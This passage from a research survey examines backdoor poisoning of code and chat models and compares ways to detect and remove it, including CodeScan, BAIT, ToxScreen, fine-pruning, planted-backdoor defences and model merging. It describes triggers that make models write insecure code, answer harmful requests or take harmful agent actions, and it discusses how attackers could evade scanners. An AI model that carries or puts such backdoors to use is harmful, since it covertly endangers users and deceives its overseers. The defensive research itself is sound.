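Shen and colleagues also tested a target that the attacker had worded in 20 different ways. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the Q-Score was only 0.53, but the attack worked just 49% of the time. At 20%, the attack worked 91% of the time and the Q-Score rose to 0.94. Varying the target therefore hid it from BAIT only when it also made the attack unreliable. This trade-off may not hold for code, because a programmer's own file and variable names vary the target without any effort from the attacker.

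### Two ways BAIT fails on code

The insecure Flask code opens a template file whose name depends on the page. After `with open(`, a poisoned model may continue with "index.html" for one prompt and "order.html" for another. The code's structure and weakness are the same, but its tokens differ. BAIT may discard `with` as a candidate because of this variation. Even if it recovers the whole target, harmless code that follows can lower the Q-Score.

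BAIT can also mistake harmless code for a target because code is repetitive. After the token `month`, a model may list the twelve months whatever the prompt is. Each word in the list is easy to predict, so the Q-Score is high.

Yan and colleagues tested BAIT on 84 poisoned code models and gave it the correct first token each time. It recovered the target in 36 models (42.9%), stopped before completing a sequence in 24, and produced the wrong code in the other 24. Its scores did not reliably distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. For example, a correctly recovered target for skipping certificate checks scored 0.72, while an incorrect result, a standard line that identifies a web browser, scored 0.90.

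### CodeScan

Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its exact tokens. It then uses a language model to check whether a recurring structure is insecure.

1. The defender chooses a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and collects 20 clean prompts for a relevant task. Each prompt stops just before the security-relevant call.
2. CodeScan adds a token from the vocabulary to each prompt, and the model continues for up to 60 tokens.
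3. CodeScan turns each line of the outputs into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammatical structure. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines opening different files look the same.
4. It groups the outputs by the structure of their first line. If a structure is common enough, CodeScan keeps the outputs that have it and compares their second lines, and so on.
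5. When no structure is common enough, it stops and saves the lines up to that point as a possible target.
6. It fills in the details by majority vote. This matters if a single argument makes the code insecure, because outputs with and without that argument can end up in the same group.
7. A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the result contains the chosen weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it moves on to the next token.

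The test in the fourth step has three settings. CodeScan keeps only the largest group if it is at least twice the size of the second largest and contains more than five outputs. If the largest group doesn't meet both conditions, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of outputs in group $i$. The entropy is highest, at $\log_2 K$, when all groups are the same size. If $H$ is above 85% of this maximum, the outputs are too varied and CodeScan stops. Otherwise, it keeps the two largest groups and follows both.

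The table applies the test to three ways of dividing 20 outputs into five groups. The entropy limit is $0.85\times\log_2 5\approx1.97$ in each case.

| Group sizes | Largest ÷ second largest | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.0 | Not needed | Keep the largest group |
| 9, 8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 1.70 | Keep the two largest groups |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.2 | 2.23 | Stop |

Six matching outputs out of 20 can be enough to pass if no other group has more than three, so the model doesn't have to complete the target every time, even with the correct first token.

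The exact settings made little difference in Yan and colleagues' tests, except for the limit on output length. When it was 20 tokens instead of 60, CodeScan recovered far fewer targets because many did not fit.

CodeScan doesn't need the model's output probabilities, so it can scan models that return only text. It also doesn't need the model's own vocabulary. Yan and colleagues scanned three poisoned models with the vocabularies of three model families, and CodeScan found the target in all nine tests. However, the user must be able to choose the first token of the model's output, which some chat services may not allow.

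### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Of these, 27 were clean, 42 had an explicit trigger and 42 had only an implicit contextual trigger. The backdoors were meant to make the models write code that left Flask pages unescaped, skipped certificate checks or accepted connections on all network interfaces. Another six models had 14 to 34 billion parameters.

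The researchers limited each scan to about six hours. They counted a detection only if the scanner reported the model as poisoned and recovered code with the right weakness. Besides BAIT and CodeScan, they tested a version of BAIT that added a GPT-5 mini check for the weakness, and a method that used GPT-5 mini to check the outputs for every token without first comparing their structure.

| Method | Context attacks found (of 42) | Explicit-trigger attacks found (of 42) | False alarms (of 27 clean models) | Average time on poisoned models |
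|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 5 | 3 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 38 | 39 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 41 | 40 | 2 | 1.0 hour |

BAIT raised false alarms on 70.37% of the clean models, and CodeScan on 7.41%. The sample had only 27 clean models, so CodeScan's true rate could be several times higher or close to zero, but the difference from BAIT is far too large to be chance.

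CodeScan reported all 84 poisoned models as poisoned. The three misses are cases where it recovered the wrong code. Someone who only wanted to know whether to use a model would have correctly rejected all 84, though partly by luck in those three cases.

GPT-5 mini by itself did almost as well as CodeScan. CodeScan's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from asking a capable language model about a specific weakness, while the comparison of structures mainly saves time and money. In a sample of models poisoned to write code that skips certificate checks, GPT-5 mini cost an average of $2.68 per scan without the comparison and less than two cents with it. However, the table overstates how well GPT-5 mini does by itself, because in three groups of tests it ran out of time on average, and the researchers then gave it the correct first token. They helped BAIT in the same way but did not help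 CodeScan.

CodeScan was faster on context attacks than on attacks with explicit triggers for every combination of model family and weakness, although for certificate checks in CodeLlama the difference was only 20 seconds out of more than two and a half hours. For the Flask attack on StarCoder2, it took an average of 18 seconds without an explicit trigger and 229 seconds with one. This is probably because the clean prompts already contain the context that the model has learned to respond to. With an explicit trigger, the scanner has to find the target without the marker that normally triggers it.

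When the first token of the target was known, CodeScan recovered 82 of the 84 targets. Both misses were TrojanPuzzle attacks with an explicit trigger. The clean prompts had no trigger, so they lacked the piece of the target that the model has to copy from the prompt, and the model left a gap in the code. In the context version of the attack, the usual import line supplies that piece, and CodeScan recovered every target.

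CodeScan also found the target in all six larger models. These all had explicit triggers, and Yan and colleagues scanned no clean models of that size, so the test doesn't show whether CodeScan detects context attacks or raises false alarms in larger models. In a further test on path traversal and unsafe YAML loading, CodeScan detected all six poisoned models, but this test has the same limitations.

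### Small amounts of poison

The 84 poisoned models had poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. Aghakhani and colleagues had used only 0.2% in their standard attack, so the main results come from unusually heavy poisoning. An attacker might also choose a rate high enough for the attack to work but too low for a scanner to detect.

To test this, Yan and colleagues poisoned CodeLlama with the undisguised Flask target at nine different rates. For the context attack, the rates ran from 0.175% to 4.2% of 80,000 fine-tuning examples (about 140 to 3,360 poisoned files). At each rate, they counted how many of 20 clean prompts produced the target within one, three and five outputs. They then added the correct first token to the same prompts and checked whether CodeScan recovered the target.

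CodeScan detected the attack even at poisoning rates where the attack rarely succeeded. The researchers found no poisoning rate at which the attack worked well but CodeScan missed it. This was true of both the context attack and a version with an explicit trigger.

The two factors in the target's probability explain why detection can come first. Suppose a lightly poisoned model chooses `with` for 2% of Flask prompts and then completes the insecure code in 60% of those cases, so 1.2% of its outputs contain the target. If CodeScan supplies `with`, about 12 of 20 outputs contain the target, which is more than enough to pass the dominance test.

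The test used one model, one weakness and the simplest form of the target, and the researchers gave CodeScan the first token. A full scan also has to avoid false alarms on thousands of other tokens. Poisoning with small amounts of disguised code would be a harder test.

### Is a full scan necessary?

A defender facing a context attack can more simply give the model ordinary prompts for the task and check what it writes. This works because the ordinary prompts are the trigger, but it doesn't work for an explicit trigger that the defender doesn't know.

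If a model produces the target in 1% of its outputs, 300 independent outputs have a 95% chance of including it at least once. At 0.1%, the defender needs about 3,000. A full CodeScan run on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can require 640,000 outputs, because it pairs each token with 20 prompts. Yan and colleagues did not include simple sampling in their comparison, though it might do nearly as well on context attacks strong enough to cause much harm.

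Simple sampling also shows how often users would see insecure code, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to use a model. A positive result from CodeScan means that the model tends to write insecure code after a certain token, which it might hardly ever choose on its own. A company could combine the two methods by using CodeScan to find a suspicious structure and then counting how often it appears in ordinary outputs.

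CodeScan has a clearer advantage if the context is narrower than the defender expects. If the attack works only in files with a particular company's copyright line, ordinary Flask prompts might never produce the target. Supplying the first token might still reveal it, as it did with explicit triggers.

### Knowing what to look for

CodeScan can find only the weaknesses that the defender names, and each one needs its own prompts and scan. A scan can stop as soon as it finds a target, but on a clean model it continues until it has tried the whole vocabulary or reached the time limit. With a six-hour limit, checking a clean model for 15 weaknesses could take 90 hours.

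Running more scans also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each scan independently had a 7.41% chance of one, 15 scans would wrongly flag about two out of three clean models at least once. A person would then have to read the suspicious code, which is manageable because CodeScan shows the code it has recovered. In the false alarms that Yan and colleagues examined, GPT-5 mini had misclassified harmless, incomplete or invalid code as insecure.

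Clean models also write some insecure code. To prevent false alarms, Yan and colleagues exempt the tutorial code that accepts connections on all network interfaces, but an attacker could then use that code as the target and CodeScan would ignore it. Comparing the model with a clean version could show whether the code had become more frequent, but an outside user rarely has one.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a blog post about their benchmark, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model has countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that looked for any unusual link between inputs and outputs would report all of these. CodeScan avoids this problem by looking only for insecure code, but an attacker can evade it by inventing a new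 kind of weakness.

The scan also depends on the language model that checks for the weakness. Yan and colleagues trained a model on the six-line Flask target that GPT-5 had disguised. When they supplied the first token, CodeScan recovered the structure of the code. But GPT-5 mini could not reliably identify the weakness, so the researchers had to check the result by hand. Without this check, the scan might have found the right code and labeled it harmless.

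When a model contains several versions of a target, one version can also keep a scan from finding another. Yan and colleagues put three versions of the insecure Flask code into one CodeLlama model, all with the same explicit trigger. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which began with the same token as one of the others. The missed version was also weak, appearing within five outputs for only 2 of 20 prompts even when the trigger was present. A user would still have rejected the model because of the two versions that CodeScan found. The miss matters more to a developer who needs a complete list of what to remove to repair the model.

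### Models that write prose

*ToxScreen* tests whether a defender can find the trigger in models that write ordinary text. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some answer harmful requests they should refuse, some become extremely negative, some label dangerous requests as safe, and some criticise a particular person. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

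The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found general jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training.

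The ranking test was easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. Many other strings also scored highly. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random strings made the model label a dangerous request as safe, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly each string weakened the link between the behaviour and the parameters that control it. According to their blog post, a search that included this measure recovered 42% of the triggers, while the gradient methods recovered none.

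One attack in the benchmark has no inserted trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained models on 592 questions about Elon Musk with negative answers and 500 questions about other subjects with neutral ones. The neutral samples are contrast samples, so this is not a strict poisoning-only attack. In the strongest version for each of the six base models, 55% to 100% of answers about Musk were negative, and the models showed this behaviour in at most 3% of answers to other questions.

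The researchers say that this attack would be missed by a search for trigger tokens and by anyone who does not already suspect whom it targets. Target inversion probably wouldn't help either, because the negative answers share an attitude but no fixed wording. CodeScan can reduce different pieces of code to the same structure, but there is no equally simple way to do this for opinions.

Still, the attack may be easier to find than the researchers suggest. A defender could ask the model the same questions about several hundred public figures and look for people who get unusually harsh answers. At success rates of 55% or more, a few questions per person would reveal a strong effect. Deciding how much criticism each person deserves would be harder, and the search would miss anyone not on the list.

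A defender may need only an approximate guess at the subject to detect a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases such as "POTUS Joe", which refer to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tested the names of a few American presidents would have noticed the backdoor even if Biden was not among them.

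As a side effect, poisoning also changed some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points compared with models trained on the same data without the poison. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such changes as a warning sign. But the defender in their scenario has no clean model for comparison, and ordinary fine-tuning can change scores too. The warning would be more useful to a developer who has kept earlier versions of a model and can compare scores before and after training on new data.

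## Removing the learned behaviour

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to retrain a version of the model from before the poisoning, leaving out the poisoned files. This requires the original data, a way to find the poisoned files, and the money for another training run. A company that has only the finished model must try to repair it instead.

Repairing a classic backdoor means making the model treat a marked input as if the marker were not there, so that $f(T(x))=f(x)$. In a context attack, $T(x)=x$, so every model meets this condition, including the poisoned one. Making the model ignore the context would not be an acceptable repair, because a model that couldn't tell that a Flask function was about to render a page, or that refused to finish the function, would be useless to the programmer writing it.

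The repaired model has to recognise the task and then write the safe call. General programming tests don't measure this, so testing a repair requires counting how many completions of Flask prompts contain the insecure call and how many produce a working page.

### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning for image networks in 2018. Some neurons stay nearly inactive on clean inputs, and a backdoor may depend on them, so the defender switches these neurons off and retrains the rest of the network on clean data. Aghakhani and colleagues tried fine-pruning on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, which they had poisoned for path traversal (CWE-22) with two passes through the training data.

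1. They ran 10,000 clean Python files through the model and recorded the average activation of 81,920 neurons, 4,096 in each of its 20 layers.
2. They switched off the least active neurons, 82 at a time, and checked the model's performance on the clean files after each step.
3. They stopped at the first clear drop in performance, which came at 4% of the neurons, or about 3,300. In a second version, they continued to the next drop, at 8%.
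4. They fine-tuned what was left of the network on the same 10,000 files for up to ten passes.

They also repeated the 4% version with ten poisoned files hidden among the 10,000. The table shows attack@10.

| Attack | Before the repair | Three passes, clean set | Three passes, ten poisoned files | Ten passes, clean set | Ten passes, ten poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
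| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 55% | 37.5% | 55% | 25% | 25% |

After the full treatment, two of the three attacks still worked on more than half of the prompts. Removing the behaviour completely would have lowered the success rates to about 12.5%, the rate before any poisoning. Switching off 8% of the neurons gave similar results after ten passes. The 4% repair also slightly reduced the model's general ability, and it solved about two fewer of the 164 small programming problems.

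Ten poisoned files were enough to cancel the benefit at three passes, probably because the cleaning set contained so few safe examples of the task. At the rate in the researchers' collection, 10,000 files would include about four safe examples, fewer than the ten poisoned files. The same set would include about 55 safe examples for Flask pages, so ten poisoned files might have done less damage there.

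The pruning step may also be poorly suited to a context attack. Ordinary inputs set off the backdoor, so the neurons that respond to them are active on clean files for the same task. If the cleaning set has many of those files, pruning will tend to spare these neurons and leave the insecure behaviour in place. If it has only four, pruning may remove neurons that the model needs for the task.

### Was it the cleaning?

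In a separate run, Aghakhani and colleagues kept training the poisoned models on the original 80,000 files, including all 160 poisoned files. Between the second pass and the tenth, attack@10 fell from 72.5% to 45% for SIMPLE, from 77.5% to 50% for COVERT and from 52.5% to 17.5% for TROJANPUZZLE. These drops are slightly larger than those after fine-pruning, although this run involved no pruning or data cleaning.

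Long training may therefore explain much of the apparent success of fine-pruning. With enough repetition, a model might memorise the ten original poisoned files and rely less on a general rule about the task. It might also produce less varied outputs, which would lower the chance that at least one of ten outputs contains the target. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

The clean files probably helped. The repair achieved a similar fall with about a sixth of the training, since ten passes over the cleaning set make 100,000 readings and eight more passes over 80,000 files make 640,000. After ten passes, the clean set also did better than the set with ten poisoned files, by 10 points for SIMPLE and 15 for COVERT. There is no comparison with a model given the same clean training without pruning, which would show whether switching off neurons helps at all.

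### Teaching a model to ignore the trigger

A defender who has some poisoned samples can train the model against them using gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step. This lowers the target's score and raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) point out in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that the trigger can then make a classifier output a different wrong label, which they call trigger shifting.

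Something similar could happen in code. On a Flask prompt, the most likely alternative to the insecure call is usually the safe one, so the shift would probably be harmless. On a database query, the model might switch to another insecure way of building the query. If a test counted only the original target, as the CodeGen tests did, the model would then appear to be fixed even though its code was still insecure.

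Chapagain and colleagues propose a method that makes a model respond to a text $x$ and a copy $x^t$ with the trigger inserted in the same way. For each pair, with $y$ the correct label, training minimises

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t))+\mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\bigr]\\&\quad+\lambda_2\bigl[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\bigr]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.\end{aligned}$$

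The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which preserves the model's accuracy. The KL terms measure how far apart the two output distributions are, and the cosine term does the same for the model's internal representations. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$.

The researchers tested the method on text classifiers in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. They compared accuracy on texts with the trigger to that of a model retrained on clean data. The method came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 combinations. But in one of those 30, which used a Mistral model to sort news by topic, accuracy was still 31.7 percentage points below the retrained model's.

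The triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure, so the results don't cover context attacks. Judging by the formula, the method would probably add nothing against them. Without an inserted trigger, $x^t$ is identical to $x$ and the KL and cosine terms are zero, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on clean data with a limit on how far the parameters can move. A defender could instead pair a Flask function with the same function in another framework, but training the model to complete both the same way would teach it to write broken code.

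### Planting a second backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant their own backdoor and then remove it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, do this while fine-tuning a chat model on data that may contain poison. They add each of four meaningless strings to a different 1% of the samples and pair each string with its own sequence of random words. The model then tends to treat the attacker's trigger and the defender's strings alike. In a second stage, they use 128 clean samples to train the model to prefer the proper answer over the random words whenever one of the strings appears.

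They also tested a simpler defence, fine-tuning on the 128 clean samples alone. The table shows attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that gave rude answers in response to the trigger. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Clean samples only | Planted strings, then removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
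| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's way of wording instructions | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to context attacks. GPT-4o's wording resembles many ordinary instructions, and the poisoned model seems to have applied the backdoor to those too. It handled only 42.2% of ordinary instructions correctly, against 57.8% for an unpoisoned model. The clean samples therefore probably contradicted the backdoor directly, and 128 of them almost removed it. The same treatment was less effective when the target was a refusal to answer, lowering the success rate from 87.0% to 50.5%.

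An implicit contextual trigger has the same weakness, because ordinary data can contain it. The contrast between the fragile voice backdoors and the durable coding-style ones suggests that how much this helps the defender depends on how much relevant data they have. A developer worried about path traversal could search public code for a few hundred files that use the safe call and fine-tune the model on them. Aghakhani and colleagues used randomly chosen files, so their result probably understates what a well-chosen fine-tuning set could do.

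Kim and Lee did not test a topic or a task as the trigger. The closest case was the phrase "As my personal assistant", which a user might well write. The planted strings reduced the attack's success rate with this phrase from 83.5% to zero, but the attacker had still inserted the phrase into the poisoned samples.

The method is also sensitive to the number of strings. With six strings instead of four, a smaller model responded to the rare word 78.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any defence. The researchers suggest that too many strings teach the model to react to anything odd in the input.

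### A backdoor with the same goal

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the defender plants a backdoor with the same goal as the unknown one. This requires knowing the goal, such as getting the model to answer harmful requests, but not the trigger. The defender first trains the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word, then trains it to refuse when the word is present.

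To see why this might work, the researchers measured how a trigger changes a model's internal activity. For layer $\ell$, the average change over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl[h_\ell(T(x))-h_\ell(x)\bigr].$$

From the middle layers on, triggers of the same type caused changes in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was often still 0.6 to 0.8. The model seems to go from trigger to harmful answer in similar ways, even when the triggers look different.

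The researchers repaired three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each poisoned with three kinds of trigger. The repair cut the unknown triggers' success rates on harmful requests from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. In the Llama model, fine-tuning on refusals without the made-up word left success rates of 24% to 88%. However, the planted backdoor has to have the same goal as the unknown one. A planted backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

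The unknown triggers here were also a random string, a style and a sentence structure, so the method's effect on context attacks has to be inferred. The formula above gives zero for a context attack because the input has no version without the trigger. A shared route to the harmful output is still possible, but this result removes the evidence for one.

A defender who suspected the Flask attack, perhaps because a scan had recovered the target, could plant a backdoor in which a made-up word leads to the insecure Flask call. The defender would then remove it by training on Flask functions that contain the word but end in the safe call. Those functions are also safe examples of the task, so they would counteract the poison even without the word. To show that the planted backdoor adds anything, an experiment would have to compare training with and without it. In Kim and Lee's method, the planted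 backdoor doesn't even share the attack's target, since its strings lead to random words and have nothing to do with Flask. If the method worked on a context attack, the clean samples would probably be the reason.

### Recognition without the action

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted and removed a second backdoor in agents built on Qwen3-8B. Some triggers were ordinary features of a request, such as the user's language (Arabic or French), a formal tone or the user's location. The target actions included changing a password, transferring money and deleting files. The poisoned samples came with an equal number of harmless contrast samples, so this was not a strict poisoning-only attack.

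In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In 15 cases, the original survived intact. In another 19, its trigger remained active but set off the second backdoor's action. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same kind, for example two languages. If this holds for programming tasks, a defender should choose a task for the second backdoor that is close to the suspected one.

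The researchers then removed the second backdoor by training the agent either to carry out the user's task as normal, or to announce that it had noticed the trigger and then carry out only the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with normal behaviour and 14 of 18 with the announcement.

After the announcement training, three agents still announced the second backdoor's trigger every time, but they almost never took the harmful action. A model can therefore keep recognising a trigger after it has almost stopped acting on it. The training rewarded the announcement, so this result doesn't show that recognition would survive without that reward.

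Better evidence comes from one repaired agent, which the researchers examined with a technique that translates activity in a middle layer into the words it makes more likely. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, an internet address from a certain range, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten in some layers. Similar words had also been prominent before the repair when the agent was given a harmless address, so they may be traces of the backdoor training in general rather than a sign that the agent recognised this particular trigger.

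In a context attack, the model *should* still recognise the context after repair, since it can't write Flask code without recognising Flask. Training can change what the model does in that context and leave the recognition in place, but later training could restore the link between the recognition and the old behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data brought out a hidden habit, which is a reason to test a repaired model again after every further round of training.

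An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same model, planting another erased only about 36% of the originals. But when they removed one of the originals using its known trigger, the success rate of the others also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. A developer who repairs one insecure behaviour may therefore weaken others, but can't rely on it.

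### Diluting the poison

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, make no assumption about the trigger. They consider a customer who sends a pre-trained model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust what comes back. The customer fine-tunes another copy of the original model on less than 10% of the data, which is known to be clean, and merges the two models. If $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the suspect model, $\hat\theta$ those of the clean one and $\phi$ the angle between them, the merged parameters are

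$$\theta=\frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\tilde\theta+\frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\hat\theta,$$

where $t$ sets the clean model's share. When the angle is small, this is close to a weighted average. Lethe also picks out keywords in each prompt and adds their definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Lethe cut attack success rates from between 57% and 100% to at most 6.6% in tests on sentiment and emotion classifiers, all of which had explicit triggers. Chen and colleagues also tested chat models with contextual triggers. One attack was Virtual Prompt Injection, which slants answers about a chosen subject, and another was triggered by scenarios such as a conversation about a bank and a robbery. They report that Lethe removed these backdoors more thoroughly than fine-tuning did. This is the most direct evidence for any of the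 newer methods, though it concerns conversation. Their test on code used an explicit trigger, and the model added a harmless line to its programs when the prompt contained certain phrases.

Merging a poisoned model with a clean one should have some effect on a context attack in code, because it weakens whatever the poison added to the parameters, with or without a marker. But the effect may be too small. Suppose the clean model chooses the insecure Flask call 1% of the time and the poisoned one 27% of the time. If an equal merge put the log-odds halfway between the two, the merged model would choose the call roughly 6% of the time. If it then generated ten independent outputs per prompt, at least one would contain the call for about 45% of prompts, compared with 96% for the poisoned model. Real networks don't combine this neatly, and giving the clean model a larger share in the merge would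 lower these rates further.

The dictionary definitions would probably do little. Explaining the word "template" doesn't help a model choose which function to call, and the Flask code is still in the prompt. Merging also requires a clean original model. If the poison entered during pre-training, as in the file-path attack on agents, both copies would contain it.

### Checking the output

A developer can also leave the model as it is and scan each suggestion with a static analysis tool. The tool only has to detect the insecure code, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether anyone poisoned the model.

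Output checks have an advantage over training-data filters against COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE. Both attacks hide the insecure call in the poisoned files, but they succeed only if the model writes the complete call as working code, which a scanner can detect. The Semgrep rule that misses the poisoned files should catch the resulting suggestions. Output checks don't have this advantage against attacks that rewrite the insecure call itself, because the model reproduces the disguised version.

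Many scanners cannot easily analyse the unfinished code that a programmer sees while typing, so a check may have to wait until the file is complete. Yan and colleagues' laboratory study suggests that human review is a weak substitute. A language model that looks for specific weaknesses is likely to do better, but running it on every suggestion costs money.

Aghakhani and colleagues left static analysis of outputs out of their comparison of defences because the output an attacker wants need not be insecure code. For example, a company that sells cloud services could poison a model to recommend the company's libraries over a rival's, and no scanner would flag the resulting code. Static analysis would also miss slanted answers about a politician.

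One kind of output check works without recognising the trigger or the harm. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stops a model when it writes more than ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 99%. The method relies on "sequence lock", the consistently high probability that backdoored models give to the tokens of their target outputs. Averaged over five attacks for each combination of model and dataset, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered outputs and wrongly stopped 1.4% to 18.6% of clean ones. It added almost no delay.

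Wang and colleagues tested only question answering and chat, with explicit triggers and fixed targets, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Code is likely to be harder, for the same reasons as with BAIT. Predictable but harmless code would probably cause more false alarms, and the changing file names in the insecure Flask code could interrupt the run of confident tokens before it reaches ten.

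An output check does not change the model, so anyone who uses the model without the check remains exposed. The check can still help with a repair, because every insecure suggestion it catches comes with a prompt from the affected context. Once a programmer has corrected the call, the developer has another safe example of the task for fine-tuning.
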